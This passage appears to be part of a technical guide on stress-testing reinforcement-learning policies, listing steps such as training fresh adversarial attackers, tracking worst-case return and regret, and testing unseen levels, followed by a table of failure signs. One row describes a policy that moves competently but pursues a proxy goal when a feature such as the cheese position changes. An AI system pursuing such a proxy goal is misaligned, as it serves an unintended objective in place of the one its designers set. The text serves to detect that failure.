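2. **Freeze the final policy and train new attackers against it.** Use several families, and tune their settings for this policy. Include simple attacks, because a trained attacker that does less damage than a simple one has not found the worst case.
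3. **Vary the attackers' budget and random seeds.** Plot the lowest return against the amount of attacker training. If it is still falling, the evaluation has stopped too early. If it has levelled off, try attackers with different starting points or more exploration, since they may all be stuck in the same place.
4. **Report the return without an attack alongside the lowest return under attack.** Measure the strongest attack again on new episodes, and give the certificate if there is one. For regret, compare the policy with a solver or a separately trained specialist.
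5. **Test levels that the training generator cannot produce.** Change one feature at a time, such as the position of the cheese, and report the worst results as well as the average. If a policy succeeds in all of 256 random levels, its failure rate over that distribution is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but a rare level could still defeat it every time.

Different failures leave different signs:

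| Sign | Likely failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest return keeps falling as attackers get more training or seeds | The evaluator has not solved the inner problem | Continue until the return levels off, then add another family |
| The policy beats its training adversaries but loses to new ones | It has adapted to particular adversaries | Train attackers from several starting points |
| Returns with and without an attack are similar, and both are low | Training stopped at a poor stationary point | Compare with an ordinary policy's return without an attack |
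| Estimated regret is near 0, but a specialist does much better in some levels | The regret estimate is too low | Solve a sample of levels, including kinds the adversary rarely plays |
| The policy moves competently but misses the goal when one feature changes | It is pursuing a proxy goal | Record what it reaches instead |
| Regret stays high in levels that look alike, while recognisable levels get worse or stop improving | Irreducible regret dominates training | Tell the policy which level it is in and train again |
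| Attacks level off far above the certificate | The proof is loose or the attacks share a blind spot | Tighten the proof and try a different kind of attacker |
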